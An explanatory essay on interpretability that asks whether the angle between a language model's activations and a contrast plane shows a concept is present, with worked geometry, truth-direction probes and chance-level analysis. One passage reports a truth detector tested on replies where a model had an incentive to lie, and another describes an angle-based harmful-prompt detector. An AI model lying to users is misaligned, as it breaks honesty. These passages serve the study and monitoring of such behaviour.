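# Does the angle between a language model's activations and a contrast plane show that a concept is present?

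## What an activation vector is, and what it means for a concept to be present

A contrast plane is a two-dimensional slice of the space of a language model's possible activation vectors, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A researcher builds the plane from prompts that differ in some concept, such as fear, and then measures the angle between the plane and the activation vector for a new text. Some people take a small angle as a sign that the model is representing the concept. Drawing this conclusion about meaning from a geometric measurement requires some reason to think the two are connected.

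Suppose a researcher writes a few dozen pairs of prompts that differ in whether someone is afraid. In one pair, a camper hears footsteps outside the tent and either is too frightened to breathe or goes back to sleep. She builds a plane from these pairs by averaging and subtracting the model's activations. Then she gives the model a new sentence, "The brake pedal went to the floor and the truck kept gathering speed down the hill." The alignment score, which is the cosine of the angle between the plane and the model's activation vector, is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Does this score show that fear is present, and if so, is it present in the sentence or in the model? How would it compare with the score for an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe?

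### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, give a compact description of the computation that follows. An embedding step E turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of blocks B then revises these lists, one block after another, and a readout step R converts the final lists into a score for every token that could come next:

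A₁ = E(X), then Aₙ = Bₙ(Aₙ₋₁) for each later layer n, and the output is R applied to the last A.

Here X is the text, and each A is a table with one row per token. Each row is an activation vector. It usually has thousands of entries, so one can treat it as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with that many dimensions. A twenty-token prompt in a model with thirty layers yields 600 such vectors, so "the activation" for a text means either one of them or an average. Beaglehole and colleagues use the last token's row. This is sensible because the blocks carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the last row can reflect the whole prompt. Each block adds its result to the vector it received. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and an activation vector is its value at one layer and one token.

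The geometry needs only a little arithmetic. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . The norm ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of a · a. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, the norm of a is 5 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

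A cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length. The cosine between a vector and a plane doesn't depend on the vector's sign either, because a plane that contains a vector also contains its opposite. A deeply calm text can therefore score as high on the fear/calm plane as a terrified one. Only the in-plane angle, the direction the activation points within the plane, distinguishes the two.

### Why a direction might stand for a concept

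The linear representation hypothesis connects the geometry to concepts by proposing that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as a sum. If a model's state h encodes concepts 1 to n, then h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector c for each concept. If this were exactly true, subtracting the activation for a calm prompt from that for a matching fearful prompt would cancel everything the two prompts share and leave the part that belongs to fear and calm. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a version closer to what can be measured, in which the projection h · d onto a fixed direction d changes steadily with the presence of the property in the text.

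The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction had support before today's models existed. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though a single direction represented gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and caution that such results may not hold broadly. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored a reported 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

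Later evidence comes mostly from probes. A probe is any rule that reads a property off a model's activations, and a linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the entries. Lee and colleagues describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but the first probes looked for the stones' colour instead of whose they were. Interventions also provide evidence. When researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

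*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also offers some theoretical support, arguing that the standard training objective itself promotes linear structure. Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch that nobody has explained well.

The claim that language models encode every concept as a direction looks false. Some models arrange the days of the week and the months around a circle, which a well-chosen plane could capture but no single direction can. In the open models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive. There is plenty of evidence that models encode some concepts as directions, but it doesn't establish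 whether fear is one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only when it names a model, a layer, a feature and a body of text. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Using the alignment score assumes one of these versions without argument, because the score treats two activations as equivalent whenever they point in the same direction, however different their norms.

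There is direct evidence for fear in particular. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. When they ran the model over a large collection of unrelated documents, the passages that scored highest along each vector fitted its emotion. These vectors are single directions, not planes, and the result comes from only one model, but it makes the researcher's project with her campers reasonable.

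### Four things that "present" can mean

"Fear is present" can be a claim about wording, meaning, information or use. The wording claim is that the text contains words for fear. The meaning claim is that the text expresses fear or describes something that would imply it. The information claim is that someone who saw only the activation vectors could tell fearful texts from others better than by guessing. The use claim is that the model's later computation draws on this information, so its output would change if the information were removed. A dictionary is enough to settle the wording claim, and human readers can mostly settle the meaning claim, but the information and use claims are about the model and can't be settled by reading the text.

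One of these claims can easily be true of a text when another is false. The dictionary entry "terrified, *adjective*: extremely frightened" is full of fear words, but it doesn't describe anyone who is afraid. The sentence about the truck would make a driver wince even though it contains no fear words. A plane that responds to vocabulary would rank the dictionary entry above the truck sentence, so it is important to test with prompts that avoid the concept's own words.

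Whether a concept seems present can also depend on which layer of the model is measured. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar activity at the emotion word in early layers. In late layers, the activity for the negated version dropped to near zero. An early-layer score would therefore have supported a claim about wording, and only the late-layer score gave much evidence about meaning.

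Even the claim about meaning hides a choice, because fear has to belong to someone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message whose writer feels great after taking a large amount of Tylenol, a painkiller. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the activation along the "terrified" vector rose in the late layers. The writer expresses no fear at all; the situation is alarming to anyone who knows about overdoses. Whether that counts as a correct detection depends on whether "fear is present" meant the writer's feeling or the danger, and a researcher has to decide this before looking at the score. (Nor does it follow that the model is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues say outright that their findings do not imply any subjective experience.)

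A model's activations can carry information that the model does not use to produce its output. If someone gives the model a ghost story and asks it to count the commas, its activations may well carry information about the dread in the story, but the correct count does not depend on it. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature becoming readable from the activations and the model relying on that feature to produce its output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can successfully train probes on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would use a probe only to suggest hypotheses, and then intervene on the activations to test them. An alignment score is a probe in this sense, so it too should be used only to suggest hypotheses.

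### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long debated what makes an inner state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns widely shared ideas from that debate into tests for language models. People in machine learning often call any internal activation a "representation", but Harding wants the stricter notion that explanations of behaviour rely on. In her example, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a model can represent a word's part of speech and can get it wrong.

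On her account, activations represent a property when they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she allows that practitioners could treat them as roughly that.

Harding defines information using mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is the property, h is the activation, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all texts are fearful, the uncertainty before seeing the activation is 1 bit. If seeing the activation always leaves an observer 90% sure whether the text is fearful, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information. In practice, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activation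 and test it on texts not used in training. If the probe predicts well enough, the activation must carry at least a certain amount of information about the property.

Mutual information is a property of a pattern of activations over many inputs, so a single vector has none by itself. We therefore can't interpret a score of 0.7 for one sentence, as in the truck example, until we know how fearful texts, calm texts and soup recipes score in the same model at the same layer.

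Harding relies on a counterfactual test of whether a model uses the information that an activation carries about fear. The test is to reduce that information, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model's performance gets worse. Changing only that information is hard because the same numbers carry information about many properties at once.

Because a model can misrepresent its input, a score that doesn't fit the text can have two explanations. Suppose a user writes "I'm dead, this is the funniest thing I've ever seen", and the model's activations score high on the fear side of the plane. The model may have misread the idiom and be treating the message as an emergency, in which case the score accurately reflects the model's reading, even though that reading is wrong. Or the model may have understood the joke, and the high score may come from the word "dead". The score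 is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how the model goes on to handle the message.

Other philosophers dispute this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, and also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds misrepresentation redundant when the question is whether a model has beliefs, though it keeps counterparts of her other two conditions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why a theory of representation needs to address error. Smoke carries information about fire, but for the philosopher Fred Dretske a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, and a theory based on that notion alone could not allow for mistakes. However this dispute is settled,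 a small angle does not establish representation in Harding's sense, because it is evidence about what information the activations carry, not about whether the model uses that information.

### What a reliable score would have to do

To use the score as a detector, the researcher must pick a threshold, say 0.5, and call fear present above it. (Assume that she also checks which pole the activation leans toward.) A miss occurs when a text that has the concept scores below the threshold, and a false alarm occurs when a text without it scores above. A threshold of 0 eliminates misses but flags every text. The detector is reliable if both error rates are low at the same threshold and stay low on texts unlike the prompts used to construct the plane. Measuring these rates requires a standard for whether the concept is present. Human labels can serve as that standard for a claim about meaning, but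 not for a claim about use.

When a concept is rare, a detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose 1 text in 100 is fearful, and the detector misses 10% of the fearful texts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 90 fearful ones and 495 others, so only about 15% of the flagged texts are fearful.

Simple detectors most often fail the requirement to work across different kinds of text. Beaglehole and colleagues trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning invented claims, in a model's answers to questions. A standard linear probe on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B was right 92.8% of the time. When they applied the directions from that task to hallucinations in general, accuracy fell to 71.0%. The F1 score, which is lowered by both missed hallucinations and false alarms, fell much further, from .927 to .244. A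 method that combined evidence from all layers did better, with 84.6% accuracy and an F1 score of .721, which suggests that part of the failure came from the probe rather than the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar problem with emotions. They trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue to detect what a character feels even when the character does not show it. On held-out dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, against 7% for guessing. But when they searched ordinary documents for the passages that activated the probe most, they found little discernible emotion in them. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues. A plane built from campers and footsteps could also reflect quirks of its examples, and testing it on more campers would not reveal the problem.

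## How a contrast plane is built and how alignment with it is scored

The researcher with the campers might start from 40 contrast pairs. She runs all 80 prompts through the model and keeps one activation vector for each, so she has to choose a layer and a token. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler studied how models encode true and false statements. They took each activation from the statement's last token and chose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false groups to variance within them, which was layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B. For text that a model completes, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes another option, which is to collect the activation at every position from which the model predicts a token of the completion.

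Scores also depend on where within a layer the activations are recorded. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, record them just after the model's normalisation steps. Each step rescales the vector to a standard length, then multiplies every entry by its own fixed factor. The rescaling doesn't change angles but the multiplication does, so scores from before and after a normalisation step aren't comparable.

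Once she has her 80 vectors, she averages each side and subtracts to get the contrast direction d:

d = (mean activation of the fearful prompts) − (mean activation of the calm prompts)

With complete pairs, this equals the average of the 40 differences within pairs. Anything the two prompts in a pair share cancels out. Differences that vary randomly from pair to pair shrink as the number of pairs grows, here by a factor of about √40, or 6. But a difference that recurs across pairs stays in d, even if it has nothing to do with fear. In the example pair, the calm camper goes back to sleep. If most of the calm campers do that, d points partly from sleep towards wakefulness, and adding more pairs like these won't correct it.

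Some researchers use two unpaired groups. Vu and Nguyen subtracted the average activation for 512 harmless instructions from the average for 416 harmful ones, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* describes using 243 examples that express a concept and 243 neutral ones. With unpaired groups, the effect of topic cancels out only if both groups cover topics in similar proportions.

### Adding a second direction

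A single contrast direction d defines a line, so the researcher needs a second direction e to define a plane. Any e that isn't parallel to d gives a plane, so the geometry alone doesn't determine which one to use. She could choose another contrast direction, such as intense minus mild feeling, or a principal component, such as the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

The two directions will rarely be perpendicular, and the formulas are simpler if they are. So she keeps d, rescaled to length 1, and removes from e whatever part of it lies along d:

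q₁ = d / ‖d‖

r = e − (e · q₁) q₁

q₂ = r / ‖r‖

This is called orthonormalising. The vectors q₁ and q₂ have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and span the same plane as d and e. They form the two columns of a table Q, which has thousands of rows.

The vector q₂ is built only from r, the leftover part of e, which can be very short. If the cosine between e and d is 0.99, r has only 14% of e's length. Much of r may then be sampling noise, which the last step amplifies by scaling r to unit length. In that case, the data determine one axis of the plane fairly well, but the other would change with a new batch of prompts.

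### The alignment score and the in-plane angle

For a new text with activation h, the product Qᵀh is a pair of numbers, x = q₁ · h and y = q₂ · h. They are the coordinates of h's projection onto the plane, like the position of a shadow on a floor. The in-plane length is ‖Qᵀh‖ = √(x² + y²), and the alignment score is this length as a fraction of the whole vector's length:

c = ‖Qᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

The in-plane angle φ is the direction of the point (x, y), measured from q₁. Choosing a different perpendicular pair of axes in the same plane would change φ but not c.

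It may not be obvious that this ratio is the cosine of an angle. To see why it is, take a unit vector that rotates through the plane, with θ as its angle from q₁:

u(θ) = cos θ · q₁ + sin θ · q₂

By the definitions of c and φ, x = c‖h‖ cos φ and y = c‖h‖ sin φ. The cosine between u(θ) and h is therefore

(x cos θ + y sin θ) / ‖h‖ = c (cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ) = c · cos(θ − φ)

The cosine between h and a direction in the plane is largest when θ = φ, where it equals c. It falls to 0 a quarter-turn away and to −c on the opposite side.

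Plotting the cosine as u(θ) turns gives a smooth wave with a single peak for every activation, whatever text it comes from. The height and position of the peak vary, but its presence isn't evidence that the concept is present. Because c is a maximum over the whole plane, it can never be lower than the absolute value of h's cosine with the contrast direction alone. Adding a second axis can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged, even if the researcher picks that axis at random.

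### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose activation vectors had three entries instead of thousands. The fearful prompts average (11, −2, 5) and the calm prompts average (5, −10, 5). Subtracting gives d = (6, 8, 0), which has length 10, so q₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The second direction starts from e = (3, 4, 2). Its dot product with q₁ is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the part along q₁ is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). Subtracting this from e leaves r = (0, 0, 2), and scaling r to length 1 gives q₂ = (0, 0, 1).

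Suppose the sentence about the truck with no brakes has the activation h = (14, 2, 5). Its norm is √(196 + 4 + 25) = 15. Its coordinates in the plane are x = 8.4 + 1.6 = 10 and y = 5, so the in-plane length is √125 ≈ 11.2 and the score is √125 / 15 ≈ 0.745. The in-plane angle is about 27°, which is close to the fear end of the contrast direction. At θ = 0, the formula for the rotating vector gives 0.745 × cos 27° ≈ 0.67, which matches x / ‖h‖ = 10 / 15.

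The table adds a sentence about someone dozing in a hammock and a soup recipe, with activations invented to show what can go wrong.

| Text | h | x | y | Norm | Score c | In-plane angle φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with no brakes | (14, 2, 5) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 27° |
| Dozing in a hammock | (2, −14, 5) | −10 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 153° |
| Soup recipe | (8, −6, 11) | 0 | 11 | 14.9 | 0.74 | 90° |

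### Two faults in the bare score

The hammock sentence ties with the truck sentence because the score squares x, which removes its sign. Even the two averages that the researcher subtracted to get d have the same score, 0.58, because both have a norm of √150 and an in-plane length of √50.

The in-plane angle restores the sign, but only if x = 0 lies between the two groups. The numbers in the example were chosen so that the fearful average has x = 5 and the calm average has x = −5. In a real model, every activation may contain a large shared component. If that component added 15 to every x, the averages would be 20 and 10, and a calm text would seem to lean towards fear. The contrast direction gives only the difference between the two groups, so the researcher must find the dividing point separately, by centring the activations or by fitting a cut-off to labelled examples.

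The soup recipe shows the other fault. It has no component at all along the contrast direction, and its score of 0.74 comes entirely from the second axis. Squaring the score separates the two contributions:

c² = (x / ‖h‖)² + (y / ‖h‖)²

For the truck sentence this is 0.44 + 0.11, and for the soup recipe it is 0 + 0.55. If the second axis happens to track something like formality or the presence of a list, texts with that feature will score high on a "fear" plane.

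Reporting x / ‖h‖ alone would fix both faults, giving 0.67 for the truck, −0.67 for the hammock and 0 for the soup. But x / ‖h‖ is the cosine with a single direction, which doesn't require a plane. A plane is useful only when the second coordinate helps interpret the first, so the source of the second axis matters a lot.

### Angular Steering: a second axis from differences between layers

Vu and Nguyen build their plane by the same steps, but they use it to change a model's output by rotating its activations within the plane, not to score texts. Each block of the model has two normalisation steps, and they compute a contrast direction after each, so a model with thirty blocks yields sixty candidate directions. They leave out a point near the end of the model, where the direction strengthens abruptly. For the first axis, they choose the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity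 to all the others, because they reason that a direction that recurs across layers is probably a stable estimate of the feature.

The second axis is the first principal component of the candidates, after orthonormalising. It describes how the contrast direction shifts from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen argue that the direction shifts because some layers' candidates approximate the true feature direction better than others, so the plane should isolate the feature and little else. They may be right, but their claim is only about sixty direction vectors. A text whose activation lies along the second axis doesn't necessarily contain more of the concept, yet an alignment score on this plane would count it as a match.

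They did check whether the second axis matters for steering by replacing it with a random direction. Most of the six models they tested then responded less well and less smoothly to the rotation. This is some reason to think the axis isn't arbitrary, but it provides little evidence about recognising a concept in new text.

The researcher has to fix her plane in advance rather than build it from the activation she is scoring. Vu and Nguyen note that older steering methods in effect work in the plane spanned by the feature direction and the current activation, h. They reject this plane because it may include other dominant features and because the model would have to recompute it at each step. It would also be useless for scoring, because a plane that contains h gives h a score of 1 whatever the text is about.

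They also built two emotion planes, one for happiness and sadness and one for anger and calmness. They rotated activations to angles 10° apart and had a separate model rate the emotion in the resulting text. On the happiness/sadness plane, the happiness rating was low at 0°, reached a high level at 140° and dropped between 290° and 310°. When asked how it was feeling, the steered model gave a numb reply at 0°, a melancholic one at 50°, a contented one at 100° and an exuberant one at 230°. So the in-plane angle can capture quite fine distinctions between emotions, but someone first has to test which angle corresponds to which emotion, because the way the plane is built doesn't determine this.

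### The truth plane: a second axis that negation makes necessary

Bürger and colleagues had a better reason to want two dimensions. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and these probes often failed when someone inserted the word "not". Bürger and colleagues collected statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and made a negated version of each. They then modelled each activation a as the average for its topic plus two adjustments:

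a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the topic average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative. When the statement contains a negation, t_P points the opposite way, towards the false ones. Both vectors come from a least-squares fit, which finds the pair that minimizes the total squared error of this approximation, using equal numbers of statements from each topic.

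The equation explains the failures. Between a false and a true affirmative statement, the activation moves by 2(t_G + t_P). Between a false and a true negated statement, it moves by 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction t_G + t_P. How well that direction separates negated statements depends on the dot product of the two movements, which is proportional to

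(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero and the probe gives no useful information about negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe classifies them backwards.

Bürger and colleagues' measurements fit this picture well. They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along it than a randomly chosen false one. t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 over affirmative and negated statements together. On topics left out of the fit, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so false negated statements nearly always lay further along t_P than true ones. They found similar planes in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statement might reveal more dimensions.

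This is probably the best-supported example of a plane associated with a concept, and the alignment score would be nearly useless on it. Suppose that t_G is 2 units long, t_P is 1 unit long and they are perpendicular. After subtracting the topic average, a true affirmative statement is at (2, 1), a false affirmative at (−2, −1), a true negated at (2, −1) and a false negated at (−2, 1). All four have the same in-plane length, √5. Only the in-plane angle distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, and the score ignores that angle.

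The scores would not be high either. The first two principal components of the truth-related variation, which nearly coincide with t_G and t_P, accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. An activation with 10% of its squared length in the plane has a score of √0.10, or about 0.32. Someone using 0.5 as the threshold for "present" would conclude that the concept of truth was absent from most of these statements.

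A low score also wouldn't show that the information is absent elsewhere in the activations. When Bürger and colleagues took activations for statements about cities and removed the component that lies in the plane, a linear probe could still separate true statements from false ones. They attribute this to topic-specific features.

The detector that they built from these findings doesn't measure an angle to the plane. It uses t_G together with a third vector, a polarity direction that points from negated to affirmative statements regardless of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the method as an algorithm, whose final rule amounts to

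probability of "true" = σ(w₁ (a · t_G) + w₂ (a · polarity direction) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b. Compared with the alignment score, this rule keeps the signs, gives the two axes different weights and learns where the dividing line is.

In 2024 this detector was right 93.9% of the time on topics held out of training. On replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave in role-play scenarios, some with an incentive to lie, it was right 93.8% of the time. A simple difference of means with a fitted offset came close, at 92.2% and 90.5%. (Whether truth directions carry over to other kinds of text is a larger question.)

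Many of the errors came from the position of the dividing line rather than from the direction. The true and false city statements separated perfectly along t_G, but the detector still called about 200 false statements true because the offset it had learned from other topics didn't suit this one. Bürger and colleagues saw much the same problem in the role-play replies. If a learned offset can fail when applied to a different list of simple facts, a fixed threshold on an alignment score is unlikely to work across ordinary text.

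### The Spotlight Resonance Method: counting activations in a rotating cone

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) uses the word "resonance" for a different measurement. It measures whether a network's activations tend to cluster around particular axes. Bird used small image autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then try to rebuild the picture from it. He analysed the compressed layer, which had 24 neurons in his main example.

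Bird defines each plane with a pair of vectors from the network's privileged basis, rather than deriving it from contrasting inputs. This basis is a set of directions that the network's design makes special. In most networks, for instance, a function such as tanh, which squashes large values, acts on each neuron separately, and this distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in the space. Bird designed a version of tanh that acts along a rotated set of axes to test whether activations line up with the function's axes or the neurons'.

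The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a unit vector along one of the two privileged vectors and rotate it through the plane by an angle θ.
2. Rescale every activation in the dataset to length 1.
3. Count the activations whose cosine with the rotating vector is at least ε, and divide by the size of the dataset.
4. Repeat for every angle and every plane, and plot the fraction against θ.

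With ε = 0.9, as in the main example, this measures the fraction of activations within 26° of a direction as it rotates through the plane. If activations cluster around the privileged vectors, the fraction rises each time the direction passes one and falls in between. Bird calls this oscillation the resonance. It was clear after training and absent before, and in some planes the peaks included around 90% of the dataset. In a control experiment on a network with 10 neurons, planes from a random basis produced no such signal. Some of his other networks showed an oscillation only when he widened the angle by lowering ε, in one case to 0.6.

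An activation is inside the beam when c · cos(θ − φ) ≥ ε, so an activation whose alignment score c is below ε is never counted. The truck sentence in the worked example, which scores 0.75, would not be counted at any point in the rotation. But high scores alone don't produce an oscillation. If a thousand activations all score 0.95 and their in-plane angles are spread evenly around the circle, each is in the beam for about 37° of the rotation, and the plot is a flat line at about 10%. If the same activations cluster at two or three angles, the plot has peaks. Resonance in Bird's sense therefore depends on how many activations share an in-plane angle, so a single text can't show it.

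Bird did take one step towards concepts. He made a signed version of the count, which subtracts the activations in the opposite cone, and applied it separately to different classes of photograph. In one plane, ships and aeroplanes fell on the negative side of an axis, while frogs, horses and deer fell on the positive side. He suggests that the axis responds to woodland scenes as opposed to sky and water. He needed the signed count to find these results, which he describes as preliminary. He picked the planes by hand and interpreted them by eye.

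### What has been tested

"Angular resonance with a semantic plane" is not an established term. Someone who uses it might mean the alignment score, an oscillation like Bird's or some other quantity, and the only way to find out is to ask for the formula.

Nobody seems to have published a test of exactly this score as a concept detector, so the evidence has to come from similar methods, such as the truth detector. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) covers well over 500 concepts, but its monitors combine features from many blocks and use a further model trained to predict whether the concept is active, so their success wouldn't show that the angle alone can detect a concept.

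One detector for harmful prompts uses only an angle, but measures it to a line instead of a plane. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found the first principal component of the last-token activations for 200 safe prompts, then measured the angle between this direction and each new prompt's activation. The detector flags a prompt if its angle is unusually large or small for a safe prompt. It separated harmful prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of at least 0.937 in all six small models tested (0.5 to 0.8 billion parameters). Llorente-Saguer used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer, but reports that the choice made little difference.

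So an angle can carry a lot of information about a concept, but the angles that went with harm differed between the two model families. In the Qwen3.5 models, harmful prompts averaged about 103° from the reference direction and safe prompts about 67°. In the Qwen2.5 models, harmful prompts averaged about 77° and safe prompts about 104°. A rule that treated small angles as a sign of harm would have worked for the Qwen2.5 models but failed for the Qwen3.5 models. Llorente-Saguer's detector avoids this problem because it learns what is normal for each model.

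An alignment score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it treats 77° and 103° as the same, because both are 13° from perpendicular. At his average angles for the Qwen2.5 models, the cosine without its sign would be 0.23 for harmful prompts and 0.25 for safe ones, so the 27° gap between the two groups would almost disappear.

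## What score to expect when the concept is absent

The truck sentence scored 0.7 on the researcher's plane. To interpret that number, she needs to know what a text with no fear in it would score. She can't assume it would score zero, because even a vector that points in a random direction lies partly in the plane, and a model's activations are far from random.

### The score of a random direction

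To find the chance level, suppose that an activation h is equally likely to point in any direction. One way to produce such a vector is to draw each of its d entries independently from a bell curve centred on 0. No direction is special, so we can choose axes that put the first two entries in the plane, which gives

c² = (h₁² + h₂²) / (h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

On average, each of the d entries contributes the same share of the total. The shares add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and c², which is the sum of two shares, averages 2/d.

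The full distribution takes one more step. Let A be the sum of the first two squares and B the sum of the rest. Then c² exceeds t whenever A is greater than Bt / (1 − t). If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, A exceeds any number a with probability e^(−a/2). Averaging over the d − 2 independent squares in B turns this into a product of d − 2 factors, each equal to √(1 − t):

P(c² > t) = (1 − t)^((d−2)/2)

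In Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4096, random directions have a root-mean-square score of √(2/4096), or about 0.022. Only one in a thousand scores above 0.058, and the probability of a score above 0.7 is about 10⁻⁵⁹⁹.

The score expected by chance falls as the number of dimensions grows. In three dimensions, its root-mean-square value is √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the invented truck, hammock and soup activations in the earlier worked example all scored below that. In thousands of dimensions, a score that looks small can be far above chance. For example, the truth plane's typical score of about 0.32 is fourteen times the chance level.

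Activations from the same model tend to point in similar directions, whatever the text, so a score of 0.7 is not the overwhelming evidence of a link between the plane and the text that it would be if activations pointed in random directions.

### The component that activations share

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation as the sum of a component common to all words and a component specific to one word. The common component dominates any cosine unless it is removed.

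Suppose, as an invented example, that the average activation over ordinary text, μ, has a norm of 80 and its projection onto the contrast plane has a length of 24. Each text's activation is μ plus a remainder of norm 60, perpendicular to both μ and the plane. The activation for a text without the concept then has a norm of √(80² + 60²) = 100 and a score of 24/100 = 0.24, about eleven times the chance level.

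Suppose the concept adds a component of length 10 that lies in the plane. Its effect on the score depends on its direction relative to the projection of μ onto the plane. Centring (last column) means subtracting μ before measuring the angle.

| Text | In-plane length | Norm | Score | Score after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 24 | 100 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Concept perpendicular to the shadow | 26 | 100.5 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
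| Concept along the shadow | 34 | 102.9 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Concept against the shadow | 14 | 98.1 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In the perpendicular case, the concept raises the score by only 0.02. In the last row, it lowers the score, so a text that clearly has the concept ranks below one without it. If μ's projection onto the plane pointed toward the fear end of the contrast direction, fearful texts would score 0.33 and calm ones 0.14. The researcher might think she had a working fear detector, but the ranking would reverse if the projection pointed toward the calm end.

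A randomly chosen plane would hold only about 80 × 0.022 = 1.8 of the shared component μ, so a contrast plane that held 24 would need an explanation. Subtracting the calm average from the fearful one leaves some of μ behind if the two averages contain different amounts of it, but the second axis is a more likely source. If the researcher takes that axis from the principal components of uncentred activations, the leading component will point nearly along μ.

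*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the size of the shared component in two ways. The first is the average cosine between activations from randomly paired inputs. The second, the mean-norm ratio, is the norm of the average activation divided by the average activation norm. Both are near 0 when activations point in all directions and near 1 when nearly all of them point the same way. In the invented example, the mean-norm ratio is 80/100 = 0.8 and the random-pair cosine is 80²/100² = 0.64.

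These values are realistic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine between random pairs of words in three early language models. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen models using one vector per sentence. The table shows six of them, along with the share of total variance that comes from the vector entry that varies most.

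| Model | Random-pair cosine | Variance in the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.753 | 14% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.580 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

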